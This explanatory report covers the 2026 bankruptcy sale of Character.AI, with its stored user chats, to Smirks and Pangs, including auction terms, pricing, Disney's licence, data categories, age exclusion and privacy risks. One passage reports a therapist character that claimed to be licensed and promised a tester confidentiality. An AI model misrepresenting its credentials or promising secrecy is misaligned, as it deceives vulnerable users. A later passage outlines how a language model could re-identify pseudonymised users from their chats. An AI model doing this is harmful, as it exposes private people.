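# The sale of Character.AI and its users' chats to Smirks and Pangs

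## Character.AI and how a bankruptcy sale works

Character.AI is an app and website where people talk with chatbots that play characters. Its owner, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and wants to sell the platform, along with the stored conversations of its adult users, to a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Many users told the characters things they would tell almost nobody else, and the sale would give those chats to a new owner without anyone asking the users again. Smirks and Pangs won an auction at the start of December with a bid that the seller valued at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* gives the cash portion as $24.7 million. Judge Brendan Shannon of the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware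 still has to approve the sale. The hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026 but may be delayed. On 3 December the state attorneys general who oppose the sale asked to postpone it by seven days, as Geoghegan reported in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026). The consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on a sale of personal information, joined the request. As of 5 December, no ruling on the request had been reported, and Character Technologies still had the chats.

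### The service and its users

Character.AI offers a huge cast of characters, many of them made by users, whereas a general assistant such as ChatGPT has much the same manner with everybody. To make a character, a user sets its name, voice, description and greeting, and can then publish it for others to talk to, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The characters also write stage directions into their replies, such as a gesture or a change of expression. Duffy (2025), in *Here's how Character.AI's new CEO plans to address fears around kids' use*, found romantic partners, language tutors and a "Therapist" that called itself licensed, next to a disclaimer that it was neither a real person nor a licensed professional.

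About 12 million people use the service each month, for an average of 120 minutes a day, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). That is down from 20 million in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Later in 2025, the company barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots.

People who chat for two hours a day write a lot, and the conversational format encourages them to confide. A Character.AI user's file holds a running dialogue in which a sympathetic character may have asked the questions, while a shop's customer file lists purchases. Some characters also promised secrecy. Jones recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026) that when two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested the service,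 a chatbot posing as a therapist assured the tester that whatever they shared would stay between the two of them.

The Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026) lists self-harm, eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and explicit sexual role-play as subjects of users' chats, which are linked to their profiles and IP addresses. The Attorney General is fighting the sale and has reason to pick the worst examples, but the list is about what one would expect from a service that offers a therapist and a choice of romantic partners.

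### Why the company ran out of money

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI, and Google hired them back in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). Character.AI then stopped developing its own language models and adapted freely available ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others. This saved on development but did little to reduce the larger expense of running the models on costly processors for every reply. Subscribers paid $9.99 a month however long they chatted, and users who did not subscribe also cost the company money.

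According to court filings, Character.AI's computing bill was $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025 (Spider's Web, *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI*, 2026). BetaKit reported that total operating expenses in 2025 were $18.5 million a month, while revenue that December was $2.8 million. In August 2025, the company had expected revenue to reach a yearly rate of $50 million by the end of the year, or a little over $4 million a month.

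Character.AI tried to close the gap between its revenue and costs. It simplified its models, moved work to cheaper infrastructure, cut staff, put advertisements into the app in mid-2025 and began charging for extra features in early 2026. Computing costs fell to $56.1 million for January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Monthly revenue rose to a record $5.3 million in August, according to Business Today. That was roughly 44 cents for each of its 12 million users, while computing costs alone averaged about 58 cents per user each month.

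By then Character Technologies was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It took in $5.3 million in August, so its costs that month must have been about $13 million to $14 million. Computing and pay (another $19.7 million over the eight months) account for perhaps $9.5 million of that. Legal bills presumably make up a good part of the rest, since CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company blamed its bankruptcy on legal expenses as well as the price of computing power and AI talent.

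The staff were leaving too. By late summer the managers doubted that the company could survive the departures, and in September Disney hired most of the employees and let them keep running Character.AI while it looked for a buyer. This largely explains why everything that followed was so hurried. At its old rate of loss, the company would lose $21 million to $24 million in the roughly eleven weeks between the filing and the end of December, nearly as much as the cash Smirks and Pangs has offered. The true figure is probably lower because so many people are off the payroll, but losses during a slow sale could easily have used up the proceeds.

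### Why the company is selling assets and not shares

Character Technologies filed on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. From that day, the law calls the company the debtor. The filing halts most private lawsuits and debt collection against it, and the app can stay open. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company told users subscriptions remained active.

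A debtor in Chapter 11 can negotiate a full plan with its creditors, who then vote on it. This company chose a quicker option, a sale under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. A debtor needs the court's approval to sell assets outside its ordinary business, so the company needed approval to sell the whole app, though it could sell subscriptions without it.

The company could in principle have sold its shares instead, but the buyer would then own Character Technologies itself, with all its debts, the state investigations, and the lawsuits from families who say the chatbots harmed their children. Rijo reported in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026) that the company approached 28 potential buyers before the filing and got one offer, which it could not use. Its banker blamed the litigation and the regulators.

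In an asset sale, the buyer takes a list of assets (the brand, the apps, the models and the user data) and can choose to take on certain liabilities. It leaves the corporate shell behind with everything else. The court can also let the assets pass "free and clear", which means without the claims and liens that other parties already had on them. A lien is a creditor's right to a particular piece of property if a debt goes unpaid. People with claims then seek payment from the sale money rather than from the new owner. The buyer must still follow the laws that govern how it runs the service after the sale.

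In this kind of sale, the chats are one more item on the list. Character Technologies objects to that impression, saying that it is not selling user data to a data buyer and that the data moves with the platform so people can keep using their accounts.

### From the first bid to the closing

Buyers are reluctant to bid first for a bankrupt company because the first bidder pays lawyers and accountants to find out what the assets are worth, and a rival can then use that work to offer slightly more. Bankruptcy practice addresses this with a stalking horse bidder, whose signed offer sets the minimum price and terms for an auction. In return, the stalking horse often gets a break-up fee if the assets go to someone else.

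This case has two stalking horses because the sale has two parts. On 13 October, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. Disney may use that technology, but because the licence is non-exclusive, Character Technologies still owns it and can sell it to another party. On 4 November, Judge Shannon signed an order setting the bidding rules, which gave the company until 14 November to name another stalking horse for everything Disney did not want (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

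Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs on 14 November, one day after the buyer was formed as a Delaware company (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million purchase agreement ("the November agreement") on 16 November (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The agreement included a $350,000 break-up fee.

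Creditors, regulators and others with a stake can then file written objections explaining why the court should refuse or change the sale. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the court-approved notice that the company published, set the general deadline at 18 November. The most serious objection came on 20 November from the states' coalition, 42 attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia, who argue that state law bars the sale of the most sensitive chats.

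The privacy ombudsman and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees the conduct of bankruptcy cases, objected to a stalking horse with a secret backer. Both withdrew that objection once the company named the backer as an investment fund, Octave Fund I LLC, and on 24 November the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). The ombudsman and the US Trustee kept the right to contest other parts of the deal.

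Rival bids were due at noon on 24 November, and the auction took place on 1 December. In this kind of auction, the debtor looks for the "higher or otherwise better" offer, so a bid with less money but fewer conditions can win. The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid that improved on its opening offer. The winning bid excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

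The notice allows a second, smaller round of objections after an auction. Parties may object to how the company ran the auction and to any changes to a stalking horse's agreement. They may object to the choice of winner only if the winner was not already a stalking horse. Because Smirks and Pangs was a stalking horse, opponents can object at this stage to what changed between the November agreement and the winning bid, but they cannot raise new objections to the choice of buyer. The objections they filed in November still stand for the judge to decide.

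The judge does that at the sale hearing, where the debtor has to justify the deal and the objectors can answer. The notice first set the hearing for 3 and 4 December, but it was later moved to 7 and 8 December. If the judge is satisfied, he signs a sale order, the court order that approves a sale. He can also refuse, or approve the sale on conditions that the parties did not write. For anyone worried about the chats, the power to add conditions may be the most useful one he has, because a condition in the order binds the buyer even where the contract doesn't address the issue.

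Ownership changes at the closing, when the buyer pays and receives the assets, including user data, not when the judge signs the sale order. Unless the judge waives the wait, federal bankruptcy rules put a sale order on hold for 14 days, which gives a losing objector time to appeal. The company expects the sale to close around 31 December. When it filed for bankruptcy, it said it would wind the service down without a buyer willing to run the platform, according to Abraham's report *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

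### Who receives the money

The sale price goes to the debtor's estate, the pool of property from which a bankrupt company pays what it owes. Bankruptcy law fixes the order of payment. Lenders with a lien have first claim to the property that secures their loans, or to the money from its sale. The estate then pays the costs of the case, including lawyers and bankers, followed by certain priority debts, such as some unpaid wages and taxes, and then ordinary unsecured creditors. A family that sued the company and has not yet received any money would normally be an ordinary unsecured creditor. Shareholders get whatever is left.

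The employees, who took over ownership of the company after its founders went back to Google, will probably get nothing for their shares. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, but the company estimated in its filing that it had between $50 million and $100 million in liabilities. Even the low end of that range exceeds the proceeds, before the lawyers are paid. The users who wrote the chats will get no share of the price unless the company owes them money for some other reason.

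## The buyer, the price and the auction

Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash in the November agreement and $24.7 million in its winning bid about two weeks later, though that bid covers slightly less. Neither figure is a price for the chats alone. For part of November, the public did not know who was providing the money.

### The November agreement

The November agreement covered what the Oregon Attorney General (2026) describes as nearly everything Character.AI owns, including the platform and users' account information and stored chats. The main exclusions were the technology licence and the legal claims that Disney wanted.

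In return, Smirks and Pangs would pay the $10 million and take over some of the company's obligations, according to Legal Reader (2026). Public accounts do not list those obligations. In a sale like this, a buyer usually takes on the obligations it needs to keep the business open, such as prepaid subscriptions and contracts with suppliers. When a debtor transfers a contract, someone has to pay any overdue amount, and the buyer often agrees to do so as part of the price. Every debt the buyer takes over is one fewer claim on the money the estate has to share out. The offer was therefore worth somewhat more than $10 million to the creditors, though nobody has said how much more.

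The $350,000 break-up fee was 3.5% of the cash price, close to what other bankrupt companies have agreed to. When the clothing chain Francesca's sold its trademarks and customer data for $7 million, its stalking horse had a break-up fee of $210,000, or 3%, and could also claim up to $150,000 in expenses, according to Bondoro's *Francesca’s Acquisition*.

A fee of this kind makes it harder for a rival to win. A rival had to beat the $10 million offer by more than the $350,000 fee before the creditors gained anything. If another bidder had offered $10.2 million for the same assets on the same terms, the estate would have owed $350,000 of that to Smirks and Pangs and kept $9.85 million, less than the original offer.

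The states' coalition asked the judge to refuse the fee and to reject Smirks and Pangs as the stalking horse. On the fee alone, Character Technologies probably had the better argument. Its search for a buyer before the bankruptcy had failed, so a signed offer from anybody was valuable. The fee was also small for a company that had been losing that much in little more than a day. The coalition had a stronger argument when it asked who would receive the fee.

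### Who is behind Smirks and Pangs

Character.AI chose a stalking-horse bidder that had been formed only a day earlier. Investors routinely set up a new company for a single purchase so that, if the business fails, its debts do not reach their other holdings. The people behind the bid had presumably been talking to Character.AI for some time before they formed the company.

Smirks and Pangs is a new company that has never run a service or handled a customer's data, and it has no accounts to inspect. Outsiders can only judge it by its owners, whose identities Character.AI wanted to keep secret.

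On 19 November the company asked the court to let it withhold the name of the buyer's financial backer. Legal Reader reports that the company argued disclosure could reveal sensitive investment plans and make it harder for the buyer to compete in the AI industry. The request had some legal basis, since bankruptcy judges can keep confidential commercial information out of the public file, and a company with one bidder has good reason to keep that bidder happy. But the argument was mainly about the investor's convenience, and the buyer was going to hold millions of people's private conversations.

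The coalition objected that the agreement named no parent company and no investors. It also pointed to a clause that allowed foreign investors to take part while disclosing their names only to Character.AI. The US government can review some foreign investments in companies that hold sensitive personal data about Americans, but it is hard for outsiders to ask for a review if they don't know there is a foreign investor.

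The secrecy lasted five days, until the company named Octave Fund I LLC and Judge Shannon accepted the bidder.

Reports differ on what kind of firm Octave is. Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*, calls it a private equity firm, while CNA calls it a venture fund. ABP Live's *Explained* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that identified the backer as Octave Advisor, a New York investment firm. Venture funds usually buy small stakes in young companies, while private equity firms more often buy whole businesses and run them. Both normally have to pay their investors back within a number of years, which they do by selling what they bought. If Octave works this way, Character.AI will probably be sold again.

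The fund's name also doesn't show whose money is in it. KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* reported on 30 November that, after the ruling, the coalition of states still questioned the ownership structure because of the clause on foreign investors.

They also object that the only employee Smirks and Pangs had to hire under the November agreement was Character.AI's top lawyer. Character.AI had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it. Both could be true, since a promise of future work does not prove an earlier connection. There is also an innocent reason for the clause, because a business under investigation in several states needs somebody who knows the files. Still, a company's top lawyer would normally be involved in a sale of this size, and a guaranteed job with one bidder is a reason to prefer that bidder. The judge may want to hear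 how the clause got into the contract and whether it is still in the winning bid.

The coalition also said that Character.AI had told bidders more than it told the court. According to the Oregon Attorney General, the company gave bidders information about its safety failures and the legal trouble it could face, but did not give it to the court, the states or the users.

Bidders normally see confidential documents, under an agreement to keep them secret, because they need them to work out what they are buying. The company also had an obvious reason not to publish its own view of its legal risks, since the families suing it would have wanted to read it. But it could have let the judge see the documents by filing them under seal, which keeps them from the public. The states seem to be right on this point, because the judge has to decide whether the sale is acceptable, and Octave may know more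 than he does about what can go wrong on the platform.

### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that included $14.7 million more in cash than its first offer, an increase of 147%. Someone else was probably bidding, because few bidders raise their own offer that much without competition, and companies commonly cancel an auction if only one acceptable bid arrives. This is an inference, since CNA, Engadget and Infobae (2026) all reported the result without naming a losing bidder.

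The company or its creditors may have talked Smirks and Pangs into paying more. But they had little leverage, because the alternative was to close the platform, which would have brought in very little.

If there was a rival bidder, buyers' interest had grown considerably since the failed search for a buyer before the bankruptcy filing. The bankruptcy may explain the change, since a buyer in a Section 363 sale can acquire a company's assets without taking on its old lawsuits.

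In an announcement quoted by Engadget, the company valued the winning bid at just over "$32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash portion was $24.7 million, leaving about $7.3 million of other consideration, which the company has not itemised publicly. The most likely candidate is liabilities that Smirks and Pangs would take over, since it had already agreed in November to take some. Bidders can also offer to pay overdue bills on contracts or give up their own claims against the estate.

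The jump from $10 million to $32 million looks bigger than it was because only the second figure includes a non-cash part. The November agreement also had a non-cash part, which nobody valued, so the fair comparison is between the cash amounts, $10 million and $24.7 million.

The split also matters to creditors. All of them have a claim on the cash, in the legal order of payment, but when a buyer takes over a debt, most of the benefit goes to the creditor who was owed it. A supplier whose contract moves to Smirks and Pangs might be paid in full, while a family with an unsettled lawsuit waits for a share of the cash. The $7.3 million is the seller's own estimate, made when it wanted the judge to approve the deal.

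Nobody will owe the break-up fee if this sale closes, because the stalking horse won. The fee may still have affected the bidding, assuming the judge allowed it. Auction rules often credit the stalking horse with its fee in each round, because the estate would have to pay the fee out of any rival's money. With that credit, Smirks and Pangs could have beaten a rival's $20 million bid with any bid above $19.65 million. The fee could also become payable if the deal collapsed before closing and the company sold to someone else, although a buyer that walks away from its own deal normally loses any right to the fee.

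The price went up even as the under-18 accounts were dropped from the sale. Those accounts were probably worth little to a buyer by then, because teenagers were barred from the chatbots and the accounts brought in little or no money. Leaving them out also made the bid easier to approve, since the states were fighting harder to exclude them than any other part of the package.

### What the price per account means

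According to the states' objection, there are more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to people who gave an age under 18. The table divides the cash part of each bid by the number of accounts.

| Cash price divided by | November agreement | Winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million US accounts | $0.48 | $1.18 |
| 18.9 million US accounts without the under-18s | – | $1.31 |
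| 12 million monthly users worldwide | $0.83 | $2.06 |

The second row fits the winning bid better because Smirks and Pangs would not receive the other 2.1 million accounts. Counting the full $32 million would raise that row's figure to about $1.69.

None of these numbers measures what a person's chats are worth. One reason is that the US accounts are only part of what the buyer gets. Infobae reports that 55% of Character.AI's downloads come from developing economies, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, so at most 45% come from the United States. If accounts follow roughly the same pattern, there are at least 47 million worldwide, and the winning bid comes to at most about 53 cents per account. Downloads are a poor guide to accounts because people also use the website, but the true price per account is surely well below $1.18.

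The buyer is also getting a business. The winning bid includes the brand, website, mobile apps and AI models, according to Infobae. The cash price is less than five months of revenue at the August peak. That would be very cheap for a healthy company, but Character.AI was spending more on computing than it earned.

This is why nobody can work out the value of the data from the price. If Octave thinks it can halve the computing bill, the subscriptions and advertising could justify the whole price, and the chats would matter mainly because users want to find their old conversations when they log in. If it instead expects the app to keep losing money, the chats, the models and the brand would have to be worth more than $24.7 million to make up for the losses.

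Character.AI has 21 million accounts in the United States alone but only about 12 million monthly users worldwide. Unless many people use several accounts each, at least 9 million of the US accounts go unused in a typical month. An abandoned account is worth almost nothing to someone running a chat service, but it is worth as much as a busy one to someone who wants the conversations for another purpose, such as training a language model, provided that the chats still exist.

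Character.AI says Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to keep it running. Before the auction, the buyer had not disclosed its plans for the data, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026).

Inc. Russia (2026) reports that in the same month Google paid $10 million for the corporate data of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt US carrier, without buying the business. Google planned to use the data for product development and AI training. It got about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, but not the passengers' personal information. That works out at under two cents a message. The price of office correspondence is a poor guide to what a stranger's talks with a "therapist" would fetch, but the sale shows that companies will pay millions for old messages alone.

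### Disney's technology licence

Disney's $20 million bid is a separate deal. The bidder is a subsidiary, Disney Worldwide Services, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026). It would receive worldwide rights to use parts of Character.AI's AI technology and its safety systems, along with certain legal claims. The licence excludes the platform and user data, including chat histories, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, which cites Reuters.

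Disney is paying nearly as much to license some of the technology as Smirks and Pangs is paying in cash for the whole platform. Disney's price stayed at $20 million from October to December, perhaps partly because its licence is non-exclusive, so a rival who wanted the same technology could bid for the platform instead.

The states' coalition asked the judge on 19 November to halt the sale to Disney, arguing that Disney had secured the deal before the bankruptcy began (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). In September 2025, Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over chatbots modelled on its characters. A year later, Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer. In all, 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees went to Disney, including Anand.

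Disney expects to pay those 66 people $180 million over three years, including a pool of money to persuade them to stay, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026). That averages about $2.7 million each, and the total is nine times the price of the licence. None of it goes to the estate. The coalition argues that the hiring put other bidders at a disadvantage. Any other bidder who wanted to run the platform would have to do it without most of the people who knew how it worked. The states also complain that Disney gets the technology and the staff while the bankrupt company keeps the legal responsibilities.

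In the company's favour, its managers say departures were already threatening its survival, and employees are free to take a better job. Disney also agreed to lend the staff back, and without that help there might have been no working app to auction. These "transition services" would help Character.AI operate safely "for a limited period of time", according to the company's release, quoted by PYMNTS.

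Whether Disney paid enough is still in dispute. *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms* (Zigterman, 2026) reported on 30 November that the official committee of unsecured creditors had subpoenaed Anand, shortly before the sale hearing. The committee represents people and companies that the debtor owes money without any lien, and a subpoena is a legal order to give evidence. Disney and the former employees had also negotiated releases, which are promises not to sue them. Judge Shannon let the sale process go ahead without approving the releases, and Realtid reports that the court can consider them separately later. If the creditors come to think that Disney got the staff and the technology too cheaply, a release could stop the estate from suing over it.

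The Disney deal affects the chats only indirectly, through the people who look after them. Twenty of the 86 employees did not go to Disney, and those who did will help only temporarily. Smirks and Pangs has never run anything, and it will have to find engineers to keep the service running and the stored chats secure.

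## What user data would be transferred

A list attached to the November agreement gives the most detailed public account of the data. According to Exame, it covers users' account and profile information, the characters they made, their chat content and related data. It also covers advertising and usage data, datasets for training AI models, and data the company has not yet processed.

The company has told the public less about the winning bid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* mentions only accounts, characters and chat histories. The sale probably still includes the rest of the November list, because Smirks and Pangs is paying more and says it wants to run the same service.

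### What each kind of data reveals

The states' coalition describes some items that reports of the list do not name. Besides the profiles and IP addresses linked to each chat, the Oregon Attorney General lists other location data and risk scores for users the company had flagged, but IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* refers to "potentially other location data".

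The evidence shows only that the company collects voice, image and payment data. In *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*, Athrappully (2026) lists names, emails, phone numbers, voice recordings and payment information, and notes that the privacy policy also mentions images and videos.

| Data | What it can reveal | Evidence that it is in the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Chat histories | Health, sex life, relationships, beliefs, other people's secrets | The company confirms this for the winning bid |
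| Account and profile details | Name or nickname, contact details, stated age | The company confirms that accounts pass, but has not listed the details |
| Characters a user made | Tastes, fantasies, sometimes a real person the user knows | The company confirms this for the winning bid |
| IP addresses | Rough location, sometimes an employer or university | The states report it |
| Other location data | Where a user lives or travels | The Oregon Attorney General reports it; IBTimes UK has "potentially" |
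| Risk scores | Which users worried the company | The states report it |
| Advertising and usage data | Habits, interests, hours of use | On the November list, according to Exame |
| Consent and deletion records | Parents' permissions, privacy choices, past requests | On the November list, where the law allows |
| Voice, images and video | A user's voice, face and surroundings | Not confirmed; the company collects them |
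| Payment data | Who subscribed and how they paid | Not confirmed; the company collects it |

A voice message or picture that a user sent to a character could count as data "related" to the chat, so the buyer may well receive it too. The buyer is less likely to receive card numbers, since app stores and payment companies normally keep those, but it would still need to know who has a subscription.

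An IP address identifies an internet connection rather than a person, but a year of a user's timestamped IP addresses can show roughly where they live, work and go on holiday.

The risk scores take up almost no space but may be among the most sensitive data in the sale. The states have not explained publicly what the scores measure. If they measure suicide risk, for example, anyone with the file could find the most vulnerable users by sorting one column, without reading any chats. A responsible owner would want the scores so it could get help to those users, so it isn't obvious that the judge should exclude them.

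In their filing, the states single out three kinds of chats: those with sexual content involving minors, those in which users disclosed medical or mental health information, and those about self-harm, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The sale excludes under-18 accounts, which removes much of the first kind, but it still includes adults' chats about their illnesses and suicidal thoughts.

Some of the people discussed in the chats are not users. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, says people often share much more with a chatbot that has a personality, according to Newsbeast's *Η σκοτεινή πλευρά των chatbots*. Users also talk about friends, relatives and colleagues, who may not know that a company holds a record of what was said about them.

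Some of what users wrote is fiction. A man who tells a detective character that he killed his brother is almost certainly playing a part, but software that sorts users into categories might not detect this. The files could therefore mislead a reader about some users and expose the real secrets of others.

### How many people the data covers

The states' figure of more than 21 million is a count of registered US accounts. One person can open several accounts, and a family can share one. The count also includes abandoned accounts, unless the user or the company deleted them.

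The figure of 12 million monthly users counts people who used the service in a given month. The number of registered accounts worldwide is far higher. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) puts it at 200 million at the company's peak.

If those accounts still exist, only about 6% are active in a typical month. Most people whose chats are in the files have probably stopped using the service, so they would not see an in-app notice.

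Nobody has published the number of foreign accounts in the sale. Subtracting the 21 million domestic accounts from the peak total of 200 million leaves about 179 million, or roughly nine in ten, but the company may have deleted many old or fake accounts since the peak. The download figures suggested a minimum of 47 million accounts worldwide, which would leave at least about 26 million abroad.

The figure of 2.1 million accounts with a stated age under 18 also covers only the US, and no comparable figure is public for other countries.

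### Who counts as under 18

Under the November agreement, minors' accounts would have passed to the buyer along with everyone else's. The company now says that "No accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data" will go to Smirks and Pangs. This removes a large number of children's chats from the sale. The exact number depends on how the company decides who is under 18, which it has not explained publicly.

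The promise also applies only to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. If that sale falls through, Immersive Holdings LLC, which the company has named as the backup bidder, could buy the platform. The company has not said whether the backup bid excludes the same accounts.

Character.AI could go by the age a user stated or the age it inferred from other evidence. In late 2025 it announced an in-house tool that analyses users' chats to help work out their age, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*.

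A girl who is 15 in December 2026 may have signed up a few months earlier as a 19-year-old. If the company goes by stated age, it will treat her as an adult, and the buyer will get her account and everything she wrote. If it goes by inferred age, the tool may flag her as a minor because she talks about tenth-grade homework and asking her mother for permission to go out, and her account will then stay out of the sale. But if she spends most of her time playing a medieval queen, the tool may miss her, and the buyer will get her chats.

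The tool can also mistake an adult for a child. A 30-year-old teacher who talks about homework every evening may look like a pupil and could lose his characters and chats. The company could exclude every account with a stated or inferred age under 18. More adults would then lose their accounts, at least temporarily, but fewer children's chats would go to the buyer. That seems the better rule for this sale, because an adult can prove his age and ask for his account back, while a child's chats would be hard to recall once the buyer has them.

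If one in twenty of the 18.9 million US accounts with a stated adult age belonged to a minor, a sale based on stated age would transfer 945,000 minors' accounts. The true rate is unknown. Character.AI marketed the service as safe for people aged 13 and over, as Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* notes, so younger children had a reason to overstate their age. So did teenagers after the company barred them from open-ended chats in late 2025.

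Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, alleging that it lacked meaningful age verification, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The company disputes such descriptions of its safety record. *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the company named age verification among its safeguards in October 2026.

The stored chats go back further than the age checks, so better checks on current users would not identify every child whose chats are stored. For example, a child who lied about her age in 2023 and left in 2024 never had to pass a check. The company could run its age-checking tool on old chats before the sale closes, but it has not said it will.

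Some users who signed up as minors will be adults when the sale is due to close. A boy who gave his real age when he signed up at 15 in early 2023 will be 18 or 19 by then. If the company goes by his age at the closing, the buyer gets everything he wrote at 15. The service opened in 2022, so everyone who was at least 14 at the time will be an adult by 31 December 2026. Some of the 2.1 million accounts may already belong to adults, in which case the sale would leave out fewer than 2.1 million.

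The company could instead use message dates and the user's date of birth to leave out whatever he wrote before he turned 18. This should not be hard, since chat services normally store the time of each message. He would lose some old conversations that he might prefer to keep, but the company could offer him a copy.

None of these rules would cover a child who used a parent's account or a child whom an adult talked about. For example, if a mother told a "therapist" character about her son's depression, his medical history is in her file.

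### What happens to the data left behind

The company has not said publicly what it will do with the excluded accounts. If it keeps them, it will have to protect the chats of up to 2.1 million American minors, and an unknown number of others, while bankrupt and with hardly any staff. If it deletes them, it may destroy evidence that families and state investigators need, and companies in lawsuits generally have to preserve relevant records. An independent custodian could hold the records that the lawsuits require while the company deletes the rest. The judge could also forbid a later sale of the leftover data, since the company's promise about Smirks and Pangs does not rule one out.

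The November agreement also excluded data that the law required the company to delete before the closing because of a valid request. This may help fewer people than it seems to, because the deadline for deletion can fall after the closing. California, for instance, generally gives companies 45 days to act on a deletion request. If the sale closes on 31 December, the company would have to act before its deadline to keep out the data of anyone who made a request after 16 November.

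Excluding an account from the sale might not exclude the characters its user published. The company's July 2026 privacy policy allows it to keep a shared character active after its creator deletes the account, according to an automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026). If the company treats excluded accounts the same way, the buyer could receive a character that a 14-year-old based on a classmate, even if her account is excluded.

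The AI models may also contain information from the chats. Character.AI uses people's conversations to train its models, according to a company disclosure cited by Jones, and the November list included both the models and the training datasets. Removing an account from the database does not undo that training. A model can retain personal information, though it does not store every chat word for word, and people can sometimes get it to repeat some of what it learned.

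The states therefore asked the judge to exclude both the sensitive chats and the models trained on them. Jones cites a 2022 precedent in which the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, obtained an order requiring WW International and its Kurbo programme to destroy children's data and any models built with it.

Doing the same here could leave the buyer without a working service, at least for a time. But Character.AI now adapts freely available models, so it could adapt the originals again without the minors' chats, which would cost far less than building new models from scratch. The states say the company told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from. If those records are accurate, the company should be able to tell the court which models used minors' chats.

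### Why removing names does not make a chat anonymous

A seller can pseudonymise the chats by replacing each user's name with a random number that stays the same across all of that person's chats. But what people say in their chats can still identify them.

Suppose a woman never gives her name but mentions her town, job and chronic illness over several months. Say one in 1,000 US users lives in her town, one in 100 does her job and one in 50 has her illness. If these facts are unrelated, one user in 5 million fits all three. About four of the 18.9 million US accounts with an adult age would match, and her birthday would probably show which is hers.

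Somebody would need another source, such as a staff page or a social media profile, to learn her name. Searching by hand takes time, but a language model with web access can read the chats, collect the clues and check them against public pages.

Software that removes names and phone numbers would miss most of these clues, because "my knee was bad again on the night shift" looks like any other sentence. Breaking the chats into separate messages would help, because the buyer could no longer combine the clues from one user's messages. But the buyer needs whole conversations so that users can continue them.

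A leak from another app showed that one person can analyse a large collection of chats. An independent security researcher known as Harry found an exposed database from Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects people to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He said he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He extracted and analysed a million messages from 60,000 of those users.

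Harry's analysis did not measure how many people an outsider could identify, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for Character.AI. But it covered about 17 messages per user, and the whole database averaged about 12. Character.AI users spend an average of two hours a day on the service, so many would write more than that in an evening, and their files should contain many more clues to their identities.

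### What a buyer could do with the chats

Running the service requires a lot of personal data, because a character needs the earlier messages to reply sensibly. The other uses below are possible, but the buyer has not announced any of them.

The buyer could use the chats to personalise the service. For example, a character that remembers a user's divorce can be better company. But the chats also show which replies kept that user talking until two in the morning, and a company that earns money from attention has a reason to produce more replies like those.

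Smirks and Pangs could also use the chats for advertising. Somebody who tells a character about his debts might start to see advertisements for loans. The platform could put him in a group of people with money worries and sell advertisers access to the group, so they would not need to read the chat.

A buyer could also use the chats to train AI models, a use that once made the company attractive to investors. In 2023 Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that then backed Character.AI, praised companies that could feed users' conversations back into their models. The chats would still be useful for adapting other companies' models to role-play. A buyer could do that itself or license the chats to a developer.

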